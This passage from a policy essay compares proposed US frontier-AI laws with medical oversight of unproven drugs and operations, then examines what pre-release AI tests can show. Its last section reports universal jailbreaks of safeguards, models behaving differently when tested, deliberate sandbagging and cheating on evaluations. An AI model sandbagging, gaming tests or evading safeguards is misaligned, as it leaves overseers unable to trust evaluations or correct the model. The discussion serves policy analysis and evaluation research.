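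The bill treats a new feature as a substantial modification if the feature needs a new assessment of catastrophic risk, so the agent's bank connections would be more likely to require a report than under SB 53. The report would list the agent's intended uses and restrictions, along with the risk assessments and their results. The developer would not have to argue that the risk is acceptable, and could publish the report at release.

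#### Benefits against risks

Under the bill's standard for acceptable risk, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the likelihood and size of each. A model that will probably bring $200 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage would meet this standard, because the expected damage is $100 billion. Yet its risk is ten times the 0.1% limit that Clymer and colleagues mention. The comparison also ignores who gains and who loses, so a very useful model could meet the standard even if it is very dangerous to people who don't benefit from it.

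The verifier uses this standard to judge the developer's framework and safeguards, not each release separately, and has to report at least every six months. After a critical report, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do. The verifier then has seven days to say whether that is enough, and the Commerce Department receives the result within 30 days of the original report. The bill fines a developer up to $1 million a day for failing to respond. It has no equivalent fine for a developer that responds but fixes nothing, although later regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

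The verifier has reason to be careful because it can lose its licence if a model it has approved turns out not to meet the standard. But victims could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. That protection may be necessary to get anyone to take the job, but it also makes the system depend heavily on how willing the government is to revoke licences.

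#### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order needs only a preliminary finding and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to 10 years.

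At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order. This puts the burden of proof on the government, as developers would want, but the protection is limited because the Secretary appoints the hearing officer and courts generally can't review a provisional order until a final one exists. The government could therefore stop a release for 45 days, let the order lapse and never have to defend it before a judge. It could issue a second provisional order only if the facts were materially different.

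The bill also forbids any federal official, including the president, from using any other procedure to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the government's reason for suspending Fable 5 had been such a risk, the bill would have required the government to follow this procedure and state its reasons. A president could still look for another justification, such as a trade dispute. Even so, the bill would be a large improvement on secret criteria and unexplained orders.

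An emergency order would probably not stop the invented agent. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. If one forged invoice fooled the agents of just over 250,000 users, or about one user in 800, and each paid $4,000, the loss would pass $1 billion. Lawyers could then argue over whether this was a single incident and whether a tricked agent is "evading control". But if the agent made 100,000 unrelated $4,000 mistakes every day, users would lose $400 million a day without any one incident coming close to the threshold.

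#### What would happen to state law

The bill would override state rules on frontier transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets. The bill would improve on those laws in one respect, by requiring developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 72 hours, whether or not anybody is hurt. States could keep general laws that don't single out AI developers. California's case against OpenAI relies on such laws, so similar suits would probably remain possible.

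The bill would give regulators 180 days to write the rules for verifiers. The largest developers would then have a year from the first licence to hire a verifier. Even if Congress passed the bill tomorrow, it could easily be the middle of 2028 before a verifier had to examine the agent's developer.

### Other proposals in Washington

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, looks more like a testing gate. The Energy Department would test the most powerful systems, and developers would have to hand over code, weights and training data when asked. A developer that released a system without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day. The maker of the invented agent could not release it tomorrow unless it was already in the programme. But the bill sets no pass mark, so once the developer had cooperated,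 it could release the agent however badly the tests went.

Senator Mark Warner's bill would give the government access to a model for 45 days. That is long enough to run six week-long tests of the agent in sequence, or hundreds in parallel, provided the developer supplies simulated bank accounts. But unless officials can also block the agent's release, the developer can go ahead on day 46 regardless of what they found.

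Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework would have to become law before it could hold back the agent. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) thinks a federal framework could benefit consumers and industry if it overrides state laws, and that a patchwork of different rules is costly and self-defeating. The libertarian Cato Institute, which published the piece, is right that the patchwork could grow. By mid-June, state legislatures were considering more than 1,500 AI bills, according to Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). However, most AI bills don't concern frontier models, and the three states that have passed frontier laws largely copied each other.

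A Senate draft based on a duty of care has stalled. Such a duty requires a company to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others, and a court usually decides after an accident whether the company did so. The duty alone would let the developer release the agent immediately without filing anything. The developer would still want good records, since it might have to explain to a judge why it skipped the week-long runs.

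Politico published a confidential copy of Anthropic's draft bill in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill in Congress. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act uses a similar test but lets the Secretary act first. Under Anthropic's draft, a model would stay on sale while the judge considered the evidence. That delay is tolerable if the model makes unwanted payments but dangerous if it is helping someone build a weapon, when a few days could matter.

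The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

Payments law is more relevant to unwanted payments than these proposals, none of which is mainly about them. American rules limit customers' losses from unauthorised transfers, but a payment by an AI agent may count as authorised if the customer gave the agent access to the account.

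### The trouble with 10^26

All of this assumes that the agent's model took more than 10^26 operations to train. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan wrote in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer, including some that set performance records. Under a 10^26 threshold, many of the world's most capable models are not "frontier models".

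If the agent's model had taken 8 × 10^25 operations, slightly below the line, neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would require a report on it. The developer would still need a framework if it had trained another model above the line, but the framework would only have to cover models above the line. The Secretary could not normally issue an emergency order against the agent's model, however dangerous it was. The main exception is a model that the developer made by modifying one already under an order, or by training largely on such a model's outputs.

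Anthropic publishes long system cards for its main models anyway, so the gap may not have mattered much so far. But a legal duty is supposed to make companies disclose information even when they would rather not.

When California debated SB 1047, critics warned that a fixed computing threshold could cover routine models while missing smaller, more efficient ones with dangerous abilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 1.1 × 10^25.

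Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, adds to the problem. The FRONTIER Act counts the computing power used in this stage, so its total would include some of the extra work. But a developer can get more from the same computing power by choosing better tasks, and no compute threshold would capture that improvement.

The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it. Yet they would have to review the threshold every two years and consider how much more efficient training had become, which is usually a reason to lower it. Changing the word "increase" to "change" in the bill would let them lower it too.

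Another option is to set a lower compute threshold. The EU's is 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models below it case by case, based on their capabilities, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains. Anthropic's draft bill also uses 10^25, which David Sacks attacked in October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November he added that the cost would fall on smaller developers and help richer laboratories. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

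Kaplan's statement undermines that comparison, because most of this year's Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 operations. Sacks has a point about the future, though, because more and more startups will train models above 10^25 operations as computing power gets cheaper. A bill with the revenue and spending conditions in Anthropic's published framework would still exempt most of them.

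Rules could also target companies instead of individual models. In a separate paper, Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating the large businesses that develop the most powerful models, much as American law regulates banks and insurers whose products change quickly. It doubts that a regulator could keep a list of technical triggers up to date. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this approach by using revenue and spending to decide which developers have the most obligations, but it still covers only their models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

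A rule based only on company size would miss a small company with a dangerous model, so it needs something like the Commission's power to designate individual models. But a size rule would suit the invented agent better than any compute threshold, since the agent may not need a new training run.

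## How medicine oversees treatments that are still unproven

In the United States, a company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, but a surgeon can usually try a new operation without official approval of the operation itself. Many other countries make a similar distinction. Medicine therefore has a strict testing requirement for drugs, while its oversight of operations is often looser than a duty to justify. Several routes between these two let doctors use an unproven treatment if they have good enough reasons. Some of these routes are decades old, so there is evidence about how well they work.

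### New drugs

A 1938 American law required companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but originally let them start selling it if the agency did nothing for 60 days. In September 1960, the FDA received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale abroad. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had just joined the agency, sent it back within the 60 days because the evidence was inadequate, and kept refusing to approve it despite pressure from the company. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. In FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, the agency's historian John Swann puts the number of cases worldwide at 8,000 to 10,000.

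Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market, but American patients still received it. The company could legally hand it out for "investigation", and because the trial had no size limit, it amounted to a release. The FDA assumed that a few dozen doctors were taking part. According to Swann, more than 1,000 doctors gave the drug to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, including over 600 pregnant women. About 17 babies in the United States were born with the defects, about 10 of them because of this "investigation".

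In October 1962, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which Peltzman later studied. They required proof that a drug worked and informed consent from people in trials, as FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* explains. The FDA got 180 days to decide whether to approve a drug, and a company could no longer sell one without its approval, so a drug stays off the market if the agency is late.

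Trials in people still have the opposite default. Under the federal rules in the eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, a company sends the FDA its plan and earlier evidence, including animal studies. The company may start the trial 30 days later unless the FDA orders a "clinical hold", for example because the risk to participants is unreasonable or the company hasn't provided enough information to assess it. After a hold, the company must wait for the FDA's permission, even if the agency misses its 30-day deadline for replying.

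This seems a good way to set defaults. If the FDA says nothing, the most that can happen is a closely watched trial, and the first ones are small:

- Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people and looks at how the body handles the drug and what side effects appear as the dose rises.
- Phase 2 tests whether the drug works in patients with the disease, usually no more than several hundred.
- Phase 3 usually involves several hundred to several thousand patients, and gathers enough evidence to weigh the benefits against the risks.

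During the trials, the company may not sell the drug commercially or advertise it as safe or effective. To charge participants, it needs the FDA's permission, and it can recover only its direct costs. These rules remove much of the incentive to call a product launch a trial.

#### How much proof is enough

To approve a drug, the FDA needs "substantial evidence" that it works, from well-controlled studies by qualified experts. For decades this usually meant two successful trials. In February, Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would normally be enough. Makary then headed the FDA, and Prasad ran its centre for biological products. Draft guidance followed in June. In its summary, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), the law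 firm Arnold & Porter says the confirmatory evidence could include studies of related diseases, results for similar drugs, or knowledge of how the drug acts in the body. The law hasn't changed, and has allowed such approvals since 1997.

A second trial screens out more useless drugs when fewer of the drugs tested work. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 100 work. Each trial passes 90% of the drugs that work and wrongly passes 2.5% of those that don't, which is the usual statistical limit. One trial would pass 90 good drugs and about 22 useless ones. A second would leave 81 good drugs and probably no more than one useless one. If 500 of the 1,000 drugs worked, a single trial would pass 450 good drugs and only about 12 useless ones. The draft guidance accordingly lets the strength of proof required depend on how likely the drug was to work before it was tested. This is reasonable,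 but it makes the FDA's judgement of that likelihood much more important.

Some treatments can't go through ordinary trials because almost nobody has the disease. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, for a rare and often fatal liver disorder with a gene-editing drug designed for his own mutation. Within weeks, he could eat more protein and needed less of his other medicine. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) describes draft guidance for individualised treatments like this. The developer would have to show that scientists understand the disease, that the treatment acts on the cause of the disease and reached its target, and that patients did better than they would have without it. This is close to a safety case, but it mainly addresses whether the treatment works. The developer still needs results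 from at least a few patients and has to persuade the FDA.

By one measure, drug approval works well. *A defense of surgical procedures regulation* notes that companies withdrew an average of only 1.5 drugs a year from the American market between 1993 and 2006. That figure leaves out the good drugs that arrived late or not at all, which Peltzman studied.

### New operations

New operations get less formal oversight than new drugs. Roberts, Zygun and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges and potential solutions to the evaluation, monitoring, and regulation*, find that North America has no formal system for evaluating a new operation unless the surgeon presents it as research or it uses a drug or device that needs approval. In Britain, many hospitals have committees that approve new procedures, but no national regulator approves operations the way the medicines agency approves drugs.

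There are good reasons not to apply the drug rules to surgery. An operation keeps changing while surgeons learn it, so a trial that starts too early may mostly measure their inexperience. If it starts too late, surgeons may be too sure of the new method to assign patients at random. There is also usually no company to pay for the trial, because nobody sells the operation. Roberts and colleagues cite a review of three surgical journals in which randomised trials made up only 10% of articles in 2010, little more than the 8.5% in 2000.

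Like surgical procedures, AI models keep changing after people start to use them. But a frontier developer owns its product, earns money from it and can afford to test it, so a lack of funding is a much worse excuse for not testing AI than for not testing surgery.

#### Practice or research

American ethics rules depend heavily on whether a doctor is treating a patient or doing research. The distinction comes from HHS's *The Belmont Report*, a 1979 document by a national commission. It defines practice as interventions designed solely to help an individual patient and reasonably expected to succeed, and research as activity designed to test a hypothesis and produce knowledge that applies more widely. If an activity contains any element of research, others should review it to protect the people involved.

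Under these definitions, a treatment can be completely new without being research. A surgeon who invents an operation to save one patient is practising medicine. The commission saw the danger in this and added that doctors should formally study "radically new procedures" early, and that medical practice committees should insist on it. But it didn't define "radically new", and Roberts and colleagues conclude that surgeons in North America still largely regulate themselves.

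The British hospital committees have the same weakness. *Hiding behind 'innovation'* (Ives, Birchley and colleagues, 2022) argues that they can't examine a new procedure if the surgeon doesn't declare it as new. Ives and colleagues want to drop the word "innovation", because it makes an untested procedure sound like an improvement, and instead ask how much is known about the procedure's safety and effectiveness in the place where the surgeon plans to use it. A small, low-risk change might need only an entry in a register, but a completely new and dangerous operation might need formal approval and evaluation.

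It would also be sensible to treat updates to an AI model this way. A developer that gives an old model access to bank accounts would find it hard to deny that nobody knows how the model behaves with that access, but could argue endlessly over whether it counts as a new model.

#### The IDEAL stages

The best-known attempt to bring order to surgery is IDEAL, a set of recommendations that a group of surgeons and researchers published in 2009. It follows the way operations actually spread and asks for more evidence at each stage:

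| Stage | What surgeons are doing | What IDEAL recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Practising on simulators or animals | Report the results |
| 1 | Operating on the first few, carefully chosen patients | Tell the hospital beforehand, and report failures as well as successes |
| 2a | Refining the method at a few hospitals | Register a plan before recruiting patients, then report every case and every change of technique |
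| 2b | Offering a nearly settled method to more patients | Collect data on everyone treated and prepare a randomised trial |
| 3 | Using the operation widely | Compare it with the standard operation, ideally in a randomised trial |
| 4 | Using it routinely | Keep a register to detect rare or late problems |

The rule to report every case in stage 2a is particularly useful because a surgeon who chooses which cases to publish can make almost any operation look good. But IDEAL is only guidance. *No frugal innovation without frugal evaluation* (Bolton, Aruparayil and colleagues, 2024) describes IDEAL's use as growing but not widespread, and cites a 2018 analysis of just 38 publications that had used it for the early stages.

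### Keyhole surgery for cervical cancer

The history of one common cancer operation shows why stage 3 matters. Women with early cervical cancer often have a radical hysterectomy, which removes the womb and the surrounding tissue. Surgeons used to do this through a large cut in the abdomen. Many then switched to keyhole surgery, which uses small cuts and sometimes a robot, and which was expected to reduce blood loss and speed recovery. Melamed, Margul and colleagues (2018) note in *Survival after minimally invasive radical hysterectomy for early-stage cervical cancer* that surgeons switched before there was high-quality evidence on survival. But earlier studies that compared patients' records had found similar cancer outcomes for both methods, according to *Advances in the Surgical Management of Cervical Cancer*.

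*Minimally invasive versus abdominal radical hysterectomy for cervical cancer* (Ramirez, Frumovitz and colleagues, 2018) reported the LACC trial, the first large randomised comparison of keyhole and open surgery for this operation. The trial ran at 33 hospitals from 2008 and assigned 319 women to keyhole surgery and 312 to open surgery. The researchers wanted to show that keyhole surgery was no worse. The trial's safety committee stopped it early, in June 2017, because more women were dying in the keyhole group.

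After three years, an estimated 93.8% of the women in the keyhole group were alive, compared with 99.0% in the open surgery group, or about one extra death for every 19 women. After four and a half years, 86.0% of the keyhole group and 96.5% of the open surgery group were alive and free of cancer. Few women died, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The estimated risk of death was 6 times as high with keyhole surgery, but the data are consistent with anything from about 1.8 to 20 times. Melamed and colleagues found the same pattern in American records of about 2,460 women, where 9.1% of keyhole patients and 5.3% of open surgery patients died within four years.

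These surgeons had a plausible argument, benefits they could see and a body of published studies. None of them could have noticed the problem from their own patients, because a surgeon who treats 20 such women a year would expect about one extra death, perhaps years later. Practice changed quickly after the trial was published. *Controversies and Advances in the Personalized Surgical Treatment of Cervical Cancer* cites a study of several hospitals in which the share of keyhole operations fell from 65% to 30%. A rule like the one for drugs would have required the trial before the operation came into wide use.

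### Prescribing outside the label

The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, which the company lists on its label. A doctor may then prescribe it off-label, meaning for another condition, at another dose or to another kind of patient. The federal rules on unproven drugs exempt off-label prescribing when it is part of ordinary medical practice. The doctor doesn't need permission and doesn't have to submit a justification, although a patient who is harmed can sue. The law restricts the company's promotion of off-label uses.

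Off-label prescribing is often good medicine. For example, companies have long tested too few drugs on children, so a pediatrician who followed the labels strictly would sometimes have little to offer. The case for relying on doctors is that they know the patient and the research. In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006) tested whether they know the research. They used a 2001 national survey of American doctors to estimate what 160 common drugs were prescribed for, then checked each use against a standard reference on the evidence. About 150 million uses (21%) were off-label, and roughly 110 million of those (73%) had little or no scientific support.

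Off-label drug uses without strong evidence may still help patients, but Eguale and colleagues (2016) found in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* that these uses were less safe. The study followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec, whose doctors recorded why they started and stopped each drug. Approved uses led to 12.5 harmful reactions per 10,000 months of treatment. Off-label uses with strong evidence led to 13.2, about the same, while those without it led to 21.7. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for, but the results suggest that strong evidence can replace official approval, and that doctors often prescribe without it when nobody checks.

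### Patients with no other options

Expanded access, sometimes called compassionate use, lets patients have a drug that the FDA hasn't yet approved. This use must be justified. The patient must have a serious or life-threatening disease and no satisfactory alternative. The FDA must find that the possible benefit justifies the risk, and that supplying the drug won't interfere with the trials needed to approve it. The patient must give informed consent, an ethics board must review the treatment, and the doctor must report harmful effects.

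The amount of evidence required rises with the number of patients. For one patient, the doctor must judge that the drug is probably no more dangerous than the disease. A medium-sized group requires enough safety evidence to justify a trial of about the same size, and some early sign that the drug could work. Widespread use for a serious disease ordinarily requires phase 3 data or compelling phase 2 results. The company must also be seeking approval, with a controlled trial under way or complete. If many doctors request the same drug for individual patients, the FDA can ask the company to apply for a larger group, which should prevent widespread release through single-patient exceptions.

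This oversight can be quick. In an emergency, an FDA official can approve a treatment by telephone, and the doctor then has 15 working days to send the paperwork.

This route clearly helped in the case of fish oil for newborns. Babies whose bowels don't work are fed through a vein. The standard American mixture contained soybean oil, and some babies who relied on it developed fatal liver disease. In 2004, doctors at Boston Children's Hospital began using Omegaven, a fish-oil product available in Europe but not approved in the United States. *Parenteral Fish Oil Improves Outcomes in Patients With Parenteral Nutrition-Associated Liver Injury* (Puder and colleagues, 2009) compared 42 babies who received it with 49 earlier babies who had received soybean oil. In the fish-oil group, 3 died and 1 needed a new liver, compared with 12 who died and 6 who needed a new liver in the soybean group.

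The babies in the soybean group were treated in earlier years, so later improvements in general care may explain part of the difference. But the gap is large, and the doctors kept records good enough for others to judge it. The FDA approved Omegaven in 2018, relying on data from babies treated this way. If the hospital had waited for that approval, many of its patients would have gone without the drug for up to 14 years.

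Congress added a looser route in 2018 with the Right to Try Act. A patient with a life-threatening disease and no approved options left can ask a company directly for a drug that has passed phase 1, without permission from the FDA or an ethics board. Supporters wanted to stop officials from denying dying patients a last chance at treatment. But the FDA was already allowing about 99% of expanded access requests, so the law removed a check that rarely blocked anyone. It did not address companies' refusal to provide the drug, which is a more common obstacle.

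### Emergencies

In a public health emergency, the FDA can authorise an unapproved product for large numbers of people. It must conclude that the product may be effective against a serious or life-threatening condition, which is a much lower standard than the substantial evidence required for approval. It must also conclude that the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. It can attach conditions to the authorisation and withdraw it at any time.

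The FDA used this power on 28 March 2020 to authorise the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for hospital patients with Covid-19 who couldn't join a trial. It relied on laboratory results and a few small studies. In Britain, the RECOVERY trial randomly assigned 1,561 patients to the drug and 3,155 to usual care. Within 28 days, 27.0% of the first group and 25.0% of the second had died, so the drug didn't reduce deaths. The FDA withdrew its authorisation on 15 June, after about 11 weeks. It could correct the mistake that quickly largely because researchers had started a randomised trial at the same time.

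For vaccines, which would go to healthy people, the FDA demanded much more, asking for large phase 3 trials and at least two months of follow-up for half the participants. When it authorised the Pfizer vaccine in December 2020, it had results from a trial of about 44,000 people, in which the vaccine prevented 95% of cases. The FDA accepted a shorter wait than usual, but it did not accept a written argument in place of the trial.

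### Britain's Medical Innovation Bill

In 2014, Britain debated whether doctors should be able to protect themselves from lawsuits by giving their reasons for using an unproven treatment in advance. Maurice Saatchi, a member of the House of Lords, introduced the Medical Innovation Bill after his wife died of cancer. He believed that fear of being sued made doctors keep to standard treatments even when these were almost certain to fail.

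Under the bill, a doctor who departed from accepted treatment would not be negligent if the decision was made responsibly. In the version that the Lords passed in January 2015, the doctor would have had to:

- ask at least one suitably qualified doctor for an opinion and take full account of it
- obtain the patient's consent and consider the patient's wishes
- weigh the risks and benefits of the new treatment, the accepted treatments and no treatment
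- register the treatment and its results, good or bad, if the profession required it
- make the decision in an open and accountable way.

Many doctors' organisations, patient groups and lawyers opposed the bill, arguing that negligence law already allowed responsible innovation. Since the 1957 case *Bolam*, an English doctor has generally not been negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion would support the treatment. Since *Bolitho* in 1997, that opinion has also had to withstand logical analysis. In 2002, the High Court let doctors give an untested drug to two young people with a fatal brain disease, and the judge warned against using the *Bolam* test to block medical progress.

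Saatchi's supporters replied that a doctor finds out only in court, years later, whether the *Bolam* defence works. This was a fair point, since uncertainty can deter even doctors who would win. But the bill offered certainty by changing what the doctor had to show. Existing law requires the treatment itself to be defensible, whereas the bill mainly required the doctor to follow the right steps. A doctor could ask a colleague, listen carefully to the objections and go ahead anyway. Critics feared that this would protect reckless doctors and leave their patients without compensation. They also saw little evidence that lawsuits, rather than a lack of money or promising treatments, were holding innovation back.

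The critics were probably right, although the register would have been valuable. The bill failed in the House of Commons. A later law, the Access to Medical Treatments (Innovation) Act 2016, dropped the protection from lawsuits and merely allowed the government to set up a database of innovative treatments.

### Macchiarini's artificial windpipes

Paolo Macchiarini, a surgeon at the Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm, had reasons that sounded excellent for giving three patients plastic windpipes in 2011 and 2012. The windpipes were coated with the patients' own stem cells, which were supposed to grow into living tissue. The surgeons treated the operations as care for people who would otherwise die, not as research. Macchiarini and colleagues reported in the medical journal *The Lancet* that the first patient was doing well.

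All three patients died after severe complications. Kjell Asplund, a professor of medicine who investigated the case for the hospital, reported in 2016 that the surgeons had not sought ethical approval and that the method had not been adequately tested in animals. In 2023, a Swedish appeal court found that the patients could have lived for a significant time without the operations and sentenced Macchiarini to two and a half years in prison for gross assault.

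The claim that the patients had no alternative would have been a strong reason to operate if it had been true, but nobody independent checked it beforehand. The ethics board never saw the plan because the surgeons hadn't called it research. Four doctors at the hospital compared the patients' records with the published articles and complained in 2014 that the articles were misleading. An outside investigator agreed with much of their complaint in 2015, but the Karolinska Institute, the university that employed Macchiarini, cleared him anyway. It reversed that decision in 2018, the year *The Lancet* retracted the article about the first patient.

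Stricter rules might not have been enough, since Sweden already required ethical approval for research. The hospital needed someone who could decide that the surgery was research, whatever the surgeon called it, and who would check the first patient's actual condition before allowing a second operation.

### When reasons can replace completed trials

Under the 2024 version of the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, the main international statement on the ethics of medical research, a doctor may try an unproven treatment on an individual patient if approved options are inadequate and the patient can't join a trial. The doctor must first seek expert advice, weigh the risks and benefits, and obtain informed consent. The treatment should then be studied in research, and the doctor must record the results and, where appropriate, share them. Doctors must never use this exception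 to avoid the protections for research participants.

Together with the American rules and IDEAL, this suggests six conditions under which medicine accepts reasons in place of completed trials. No single law imposes all six on every unproven treatment:

| Condition | Where it is law | Where it is guidance or missing |
|---|---|---|
| No good alternative | Expanded access and emergency use in the US | Guidance in the Declaration of Helsinki; not required for off-label prescribing or new operations |
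| Few patients | Expanded access, where larger groups need more evidence | Guidance in the early IDEAL stages; no limit for emergency use or off-label prescribing |
| Informed consent | Expanded access; ordinary consent law also covers operations | Patients may not learn that a prescription is off-label; emergency use requires information and usually a right to refuse |
| Review by others | Expanded access (the FDA and an ethics board) and emergency use (the FDA) | Local hospital policy for many new operations; missing for off-label prescribing |
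| Recorded results | Expanded access; the FDA can also require reports on emergency use | Guidance in IDEAL and the Declaration of Helsinki; no general duty for off-label prescribing |
| Early move to formal study | Widespread expanded access, which needs a controlled trial under way or complete | Guidance in the Belmont Report, IDEAL and the Declaration of Helsinki |

The Belmont Report, the Declaration of Helsinki and IDEAL don't by themselves legally bind a surgeon, though a court or an employer may use them to judge what a careful doctor would have done. This matters because the conditions have the least legal force for new operations and off-label prescribing, where doctors use unproven treatments most freely.

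The conditions also depend on one another. Consent offers little protection if the surgeon describes the alternatives wrongly, so someone else has to review the surgeon's account. Recorded results can mislead without a proper comparison, as the early studies of keyhole surgery did. The fish-oil treatment met all the conditions reasonably well. It began with sick babies who had no good alternative, the doctors had the FDA's permission, and they published results that others could check.

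The invented agent would fail the first condition, because its users can pay their own bills. In medicine, a product that failed that condition could still be tested on people. Healthy volunteers often take new drugs in phase 1, but they do so in a formal study with a fixed number of participants, a written plan and a regulator that can stop it. The 30-day trial with 5,000 volunteers would fit this model well, provided someone outside the company reviewed the plan first, but launching the agent to everyone based on a good argument would not.

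Consent would be harder to arrange than in most drug trials. A volunteer who takes a new pill mainly risks their own health, but the agent reads and answers emails from people who never agreed to take part. Volunteers could send the agent's drafts themselves, which would help, but the untested system would still process their correspondents' private information.

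## What tests before release can and cannot show

Test results for a frontier model may not hold after release, because the developer may change the model after testing it, or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Drug trials avoid both problems, since patients later take the same pill that was tested, and it works the same way whether or not anyone is running a trial. People who favour required tests, written reasons or action after release disagree partly over how much they can still learn from tests.

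### Four kinds of test

Capability tests measure what a model can do. An evaluator might give it a practice network to break into, or an AI research task, and see how far it gets. Success proves that the model has the ability, but a model that fails might still succeed with better tools, more time or more attempts. Ziosi and colleagues add that these tests don't measure risk directly, since risk also depends on who uses the model and for what.

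Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get round a model's protections. Specialists often look for a "universal" jailbreak, which works against the model's safety rules in general. In its first report on trends in frontier AI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it could bypass the protections of every system it had tested. But the time its specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement, according to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Even a good result therefore doesn't show that a model is secure, because the need for several hours of expert work will stop most casual users but not a well-funded group.

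In behaviour tests, evaluators put a model in situations where it could lie, cheat or exceed its instructions, and count how often it does. A pass is evidence that the model behaves well in similar situations. Results also depend on which safeguards are in place during the test. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards of the released product, and found that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The released product may still be safe, but its safety depends more on the added safeguards.

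Finally, some trials measure how much a model helps people. Ideally, evaluators randomly assign participants to work with or without the model. If both groups do about equally well, people with similar skills probably won't gain much from the model in the same amount of time. Ziosi and colleagues note that tests with a representative number of people are uncommon, partly because they are slow and expensive.

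Such trials can also be hard to interpret. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's results from a trial in which experts used Claude Mythos 5.2 for 16 hours on two research scenarios. Graders gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but they estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have done the work in the time without the model. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 fell short of its threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees but reasonably asks what result would have crossed it.

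For the invented agent, the four kinds of test might look like this:

| Kind of test | What the evaluator does | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Asks the agent to make a payment above its spending cap, with a prize for engineers who help it succeed | The agent can't get past the cap with that much help |
| Safeguards | Hires fraud specialists to send it false invoices for two weeks | Similar attackers will probably need more than two weeks |
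| Behaviour | Leaves it alone with simulated accounts for a week at a time | It seldom makes unwanted payments in weeks like those |
| Trial with people | Asks volunteers to plan a mock fraud, half of them with the agent | The agent gives people like them little help with fraud |

The developer's 30,000 clean runs belong in the third row, except that none lasted longer than a day. They provide very little evidence about the other three rows.

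### Abilities that testers miss

Testers may miss an ability that a model has. According to Ziosi and colleagues, this can happen because testers give the model less computing power for reasoning, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will have, and because even small changes in a task's wording can alter the score.

An evaluator can miss a capability by giving the model too few attempts. Suppose a model can break into a certain system once in every 200 attempts, on average. An evaluator who stops after 20 attempts has about a 90% chance of seeing no success and may report that the model can't do it. A criminal who lets the model try 1,000 times is almost certain to get in.

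Tests can also be too easy. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the most difficult practice network AISI had built. When a model completes the hardest test available, the evaluator can't tell how much more it could do.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that some models can do this when told to. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports AISI's conclusion that, as of January, there was not yet evidence of models doing so spontaneously. This is only mildly reassuring, since successful sandbagging would look like an ordinary low score.

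Cheating distorts results too, usually by making a model look better at the task than it is. AISI built an automated monitor to find cheating in its capability tests. It treats the monitor's counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts contributed to, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that test results before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. Capability tests are still useful, but these limits mean that a high score deserves more trust than a low one, and a developer seeking permission to release a model usually needs a low score.

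### An early version and limited access

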